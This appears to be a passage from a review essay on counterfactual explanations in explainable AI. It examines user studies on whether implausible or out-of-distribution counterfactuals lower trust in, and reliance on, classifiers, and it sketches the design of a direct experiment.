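REVISE's generative model produces pixels like those in the data, which improves its outlier factor. But REVISE stops changing the image once the classifier's answer changes, when the classifier may still be unsure, and this lowers its score under dropout. Neither score measures whether a person would object to the picture. On the doodles, REVISE had the best IM1 score instead of the worst, though the score excludes the many doodles for which REVISE failed to produce a counterfactual.

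### What noticing depends on

Knowledge of the subject helps people spot counterfactuals that have visible faults. Ophthalmologists recognised more of the older method's retinal photographs as generated than AI researchers did, and they had a clear advantage with the scans. The diffusion photographs had few visible faults, and ophthalmologists of every level of experience performed close to chance on them. Anyone can spot a blatant contradiction in a loan application, but a loan officer might notice a combination of income, debt and credit history that no real borrower has, while the applicant might miss it.

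The faults that can occur depend on the type of data. A diffusion model could convincingly add small spots to a retinal photograph but struggled to rebuild the layers in a scan. The radiologists' lower ratings for larger altered areas fit the same pattern. An edit to a form may change only one number, but if that number contradicts another, generating it more skilfully won't hide the contradiction.

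How the system presents the explanation also affects what people can notice. The students who rated houses saw every feature, whereas a bank would probably tell an applicant only what needs to change. "If you had worked for ten years, you would have got the loan" does not seem strange by itself. An applicant who is too young to have worked that long will see the problem, but an employee who reads a list of such sentences without the applications may not. Short explanations can therefore hide the contradictions that methods favouring few changes tend to produce.

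Repeated exposure makes faults easier to spot. After the retinal study, raters said they had quickly learned to recognise the overly regular patterns in the artificial scans. They could also compare each counterfactual with two real images shown beside it. A doctor who uses a tool every day could learn to recognise its typical faults in the same way, but a loan applicant who receives a single explanation gets no such practice.

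People also doubt real cases, as the ratings of houses and mammograms show. This limits how much a developer can gain by removing OOD counterfactuals. Suppose 5% of explanations are OOD, and people reject 60% of those and 40% of the realistic ones. They would reject 41% of all explanations, and replacing every OOD counterfactual with a realistic one would lower this only to 40%. If the OOD counterfactuals were obvious, so that people rejected 90% of them and only 10% of the realistic ones, the same replacement would lower the share rejected from 14% to 10%.

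## Whether implausible explanations reduce trust

A loan officer may dismiss an absurd counterfactual and go on using the model's decisions, so ratings of realism cannot show whether implausible counterfactuals drive users away. Experiments on trust come closer, although researchers use the word for at least three things:

- *Stated trust* is what people report, usually in a questionnaire.
- *Reliance* is what they do, such as following the system's advice or choosing it over their own judgment.
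- *Warranted trust* is trust in a system that deserves it.

The loan officer might rate the model four out of five for trust but override half of its refusals. Whether she should depends on whether she or the model is right more often. If the model is inaccurate, an explanation that makes her rely on it less helps.

Keane and colleagues predict that people will abandon a system, which is a claim about reliance. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note that studies typically measure stated trust instead, using questionnaires that critics consider unreliable and easy to misinterpret.

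### Bad explanations from equally accurate systems

If a system with worse explanations also makes more mistakes, nobody can tell which lowered people's trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, avoided this problem by simulating a program that sorted photographs into cats and dogs. Each of 60 students reviewed 40 photographs with the program's answers, which were right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw only the answers. Others also saw red boxes around the areas the program had supposedly used, which were either distinctive features such as eyes, ears and paws, or patches of background and nondescript fur. Nourani and colleagues drew the boxes by hand and had 14 people check that they seemed as sensible or senseless as intended.

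The students then guessed whether the program would correctly classify each of 50 new photographs. Those who had seen senseless boxes expected more mistakes than either of the other groups, although they had watched the program succeed just as often. The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in these expectations. The effect was smaller when the students estimated the program's accuracy directly. Their estimates were significantly lower with senseless boxes than with no boxes, but not significantly lower than with sensible boxes. The pattern was similar at both levels of accuracy. Sensible boxes did not measurably raise the estimates above those of students who saw no explanation.

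The low estimates, which Nourani and colleagues describe as a misjudgment, may have been partly reasonable. A program that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could do well on 40 photographs and fail on the next 50. Students who expected this were using the explanations as evidence about the program, which is one purpose of explanations. Their reduced trust would have been warranted if the boxes had described a real classifier.

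Nourani and colleagues point out that an explanation can make no sense to people and still describe the model accurately. This is an important similarity between the senseless boxes and OOD counterfactuals such as the 22-year-old applicant. But the students saw 40 senseless explanations in a row, whereas Keane and colleagues are concerned about a method that fails only some of the time. The students also never had to decide whether to use the program, and there were only about ten students for each combination of explanation and accuracy.

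Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured behaviour as well as stated trust. They analysed responses from 286 people who imagined running a company's social media account. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's answers beside them. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw only its answers, while others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random.

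To check the highlights, Papenmeier and colleagues gave the classifier only the highlighted words. With the influential words, its answer matched its answer for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, on average. With the random words, the answers matched between 64% and 74% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The table shows the results for the two better classifiers. The percentages cover occasions when a participant had first disagreed with the classifier.

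| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Average stated trust | Switched to its answer when it was right | Switched to its answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |

For the classifier that was right 76% of the time, random words lowered stated trust by 0.4 points (about 0.8 standard deviations). People who saw them also seemed less willing to accept correct advice. These results are some of the best evidence for Keane and colleagues' view, because the classifier's answers were equally good in all three groups. However, Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

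For the most accurate classifier, participants' reported trust did not match their behavior. Those who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong (6%), while those who saw the influential words were the most likely to do so (36%). Each participant had at most one opportunity to make this error, and the groups averaged about 32 people, so these percentages may represent only about two people and eleven. The worst classifier received a trust score of about 2 whatever explanation came with it.

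Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention to the 76%-accurate classifier because it made three or four mistakes in every 15 tweets. If so, odd explanations would reduce trust most in systems that are useful but make noticeable mistakes. Users of a nearly perfect system might not examine its explanations closely, and users of a terrible system would already have little trust in it.

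Random highlights are worse explanations than most OOD counterfactuals because they are false as well as senseless. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) notes that even accurate explanations can be jarring if they don't fit human logic. For example, highlighting the words that influenced the 97% classifier lowered stated trust as much as highlighting random words did. Papenmeier and colleagues think this happened because people expected human reasons and saw statistical ones. Explanations that are true to the model may therefore not be enough to protect trust, and might even reduce it.

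As in the study with cats and dogs, one group saw only bad explanations. Random highlights on every tweet lowered trust in the 76% classifier by 0.4 points. If the loss of trust is proportional to the share of bad explanations, random highlights on 5% of tweets would lower it by 0.02 points, which is too little for a questionnaire of this size to detect. One absurd explanation might reduce trust disproportionately because people remember it, but neither experiment tested this.

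People sometimes accept explanations with no content. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. The difference between sensible and nonsensical reasons was small until the request became more burdensome, when people paid attention and sensible reasons worked better.

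A refused loan applicant has a lot at stake and will probably read her explanation carefully, while an employee who processes a hundred refusals a month may notice only that each has an explanation attached. So although frequent users are the most likely to encounter an implausible counterfactual, as calculated earlier, they may also be the least likely to read it closely.

### Experiments with counterfactuals

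A bad explanation can fail to increase trust as a good one would, or it can make people trust the system less than they would with no explanation. Researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanations to distinguish these effects. It is also uncertain whether good counterfactual explanations increase trust.

Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw feature importance scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or an *interval counterfactual*, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. For example, an ordinary counterfactual might show that a house would be in a higher price bracket with 120 square metres of floor space, while an interval counterfactual might give a range of 115 to 140 square metres.

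In the final part of the experiment, participants chose whether the model or their own estimate would set the price of each house, which measures reliance directly. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, people in every group chose the model more than half the time, and the type of explanation no longer made a significant difference.

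The extra reliance appears to have been warranted, since people generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model. But it did not come from a measurably better understanding of how the model worked. When participants tried to predict the model's answers for new houses in another part of the experiment, no group did significantly better than the others.

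Röber and colleagues compared each kind of explanation with no explanation, so their results on reliance do not establish that intervals work better than single values. They also did not vary how plausible the counterfactuals were. A range may look more natural than an oddly exact number, such as 2.312 rooms for a house, but it can also include impossible cases. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would approve people aged 22 to 35 with 10 to 15 years of work experience. Each range is ordinary, but together they include a 22-year-old who has worked since the age of seven.

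The lack of an effect from ordinary counterfactuals is the more important result for Keane and colleagues' argument. If good counterfactuals do little or nothing to increase people's reliance on a model, implausible ones have little benefit to undo. They could reduce reliance only by making people distrust the model's predictions themselves.

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, examined whether better counterfactuals produce more trust. They adapted the Alien Zoo game, in which players learn what to feed imaginary aliens. One group received counterfactuals from DiCE, which offers several small changes. Another received them from UFCE, which asks users which features they want to change and by how much, then looks for the closest workable solution among nearby cases. Players could also set ranges for DiCE. A third group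 received no explanations. The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants.

Players who saw UFCE's counterfactuals scored higher than those who saw DiCE's, and both groups did better than players without explanations. Yet when all three groups rated their trust in the system's predictions, there was no significant difference between them (p = 0.951). The two groups with explanations did differ in some of their opinions of the suggestions:

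| Statement (higher means more agreement) | UFCE | DiCE | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident in the suggestions | 3.95 | 3.57 | 0.04 |
| I do not feel safe relying on them | 2.14 | 2.87 | 0.009 |
| I did not use them | 2.25 | 2.83 | 0.026 |
| I do not trust them | 2.25 | 2.43 | 0.796 |

These results suggest that people can judge explanations separately from the system. Players had more confidence in UFCE's suggestions without trusting the system more. A user who makes this distinction could ignore a bad counterfactual and keep using the classifier. But the study was small, and Suffian and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the three groups. They also compared UFCE and DiCE on 16 statements and found four significant differences, none of which would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

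Suffian and colleagues write that people relied more on UFCE's suggestions than on the other method's. The evidence includes participants' own reports of whether they used the suggestions, so it is weaker than a record of each decision to accept or ignore them. The task was also set in an alien world, where no diet would seem implausible, so the two methods may have differed only in how useful their suggestions were.

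Surprising explanations can also fail to help without doing visible harm. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a program to recognise. To explain its answers, the program showed either drawings from the same class, such as other avocados, or similar drawings from different classes, such as pears and potatoes. When the program had failed to recognise a drawing, examples from the same class improved people's understanding of it and their opinion of its abilities, but examples from other classes did not. Cai and colleagues thought people found the comparisons with other classes surprising, while Delaney and colleagues suggest that showing several other classes at once may have been the problem. The experiment did not test OOD counterfactuals, because all the examples were drawings by people.

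The same review covers an experiment in which Arjun Akula and colleagues compared several methods, including three counterfactual ones. They measured "justified trust", which they defined as how well people's answers agreed with the model's predictions for test images. Their own method scored highest. But they divided 20 machine-learning experts among ten groups and showed each expert only five test images, so each method's result among experts rests on ten answers from two people. A second experiment, with 60 non-experts, had six people per group.

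Rating studies have larger samples but provide less direct evidence. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, presents CounterEval, a dataset in which more than 200 people rated counterfactuals on qualities including feasibility, trust, completeness and complexity. Domnich then modelled overall satisfaction from these ratings. Such data can show which ratings are related, but not whether an infeasible counterfactual causes distrust, because someone who dislikes an explanation may rate it low on every question, much as people did in Liedeker and colleagues' study. A low rating for one explanation also doesn't show whether the person would stop using the system.

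### Trusting too much

Keane and colleagues worry that bad explanations will make people abandon good systems, but explanations may also make people rely on bad systems. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues point out that explaining a system's wrong answer may produce a misleading explanation, which is a particular concern when users cannot easily judge whether the answer is correct. Many medical and lending decisions are hard for users to judge.

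Jasper van der Waa and colleagues illustrated the risk in an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants received contrastive rules, which explain why the app recommended one dose and not another. According to Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, these participants felt that they understood the app better than people without explanations did. But neither the rules nor contrastive examples helped people predict what the app would do, and people tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. People's stated understanding and their reliance on the app were therefore both poor guides to whether they should trust it.

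Warren and colleagues ran a similar test with 127 people and an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In the first half, participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The third group saw only a description of the result. In the second half, everyone made 40 more guesses without feedback.

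| Explanation | Correct predictions | Total satisfaction score | Total trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People trusted the app significantly more with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but they did not predict its answers significantly better. This suggests that people may prefer one form of explanation without learning more from it. However, it is weak evidence that counterfactuals create undue trust, because compared with no explanation, counterfactuals significantly improved people's predictions, while the increase in trust was not significant (p = 0.101). Part of the trust gap may also come from causal explanations lowering trust, although that decrease was not significant either. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals were no more misleading in this respect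 than plain descriptions.

The app also applied a standard formula for blood alcohol, so its answers were approximately right and trust in it was largely warranted. The experiment therefore could not show whether counterfactuals would lead people to trust an inaccurate app. It also could not show how implausible counterfactuals would affect trust, because Warren and colleagues kept the values within realistic limits.

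Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. Some participants learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also saw nine counterfactuals, each changing one fact about Tom. Some were sensible, such as having an advanced degree. Others were odd, such as the claim that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each fact, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected it to be associated with a higher salary, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

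People who saw the counterfactuals recommended the actions more strongly than those who saw only the prediction, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the facts predicted salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what causes a high salary, although the system had found only correlations. The explanations made no significant difference for a degree or the choice between public and private employers, which people already believed could affect pay. The effect came from the other facts, including sleeping longer, owning a smart watch and renting a penthouse.

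These participants became more willing to recommend the system's suggested actions after seeing several silly explanations, which suggests that users don't simply dismiss a system when it shows them something silly. The effect was small, however, and people still gave low ratings to actions such as buying a plant. They were also advising an imaginary friend, so a bad recommendation had no consequences for them.

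The office plant is odd for a different reason than the 22-year-old with ten years of work experience. Plenty of well-paid people own office plants, so a formula might score the changed version of Tom as entirely normal, but the idea that a plant would raise his pay seems strange. A bank could therefore remove every OOD counterfactual and still give customers useless advice. An impossible counterfactual is at least harder to act on, because no 22-year-old can acquire ten years of experience.

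A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors they use may not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations describe only these correlations. Among people who saw counterfactuals, those who had read the note gave significantly weaker recommendations (p = 0.01), similar to those of people who had seen only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn did not measure whether the note also affected participants' trust in the system.

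### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments showed people OOD and in-distribution counterfactuals from the same model and then measured whether they relied on that model. Delaney and colleagues do not describe such an experiment in their review of user tests. Förster and colleagues compared counterfactuals from different methods but asked about realism, and Kuhl and colleagues measured how well people played a game in which nothing was implausible. The claim that implausible counterfactuals reduce trust is therefore still an inference from other kinds of explanation and other kinds of error.

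A direct test would change only the explanations and keep the model and its decisions the same. One group might see only realistic counterfactuals, a second might see one impossible counterfactual in every twenty, and a third might see only impossible ones. A fourth group, given no explanations, would show whether implausible counterfactuals are worse than none. Participants would need to know enough about the subject to notice when a counterfactual is implausible, so a familiar subject such as loans or house prices would work better than an invented one such as alien diets.

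The test would also have to distinguish between good and bad advice. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right. People who see realistic counterfactuals follow 90% of its correct decisions and 60% of its mistakes. People who see impossible ones become more suspicious and follow 80% and 30%:

| | Decisions followed | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic counterfactuals | 84 | 80 |
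| Impossible counterfactuals | 70 | 78 |

Reliance falls by a sixth, but the final decisions are almost as good because people catch more of the model's mistakes. If the same drop in reliance came entirely from people rejecting the model's correct decisions, the number of correct final decisions would fall from 80 to 66. Readers could not distinguish these outcomes if a study reported only how often people followed the model.

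Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. If each person made a single decision, researchers would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliance from 70% to 60%. Asking each person for many decisions would reduce that number and show whether people stop relying on the model after the first impossible counterfactual, lose trust gradually as they see more, or learn to ignore the explanations and keep following the model's decisions.
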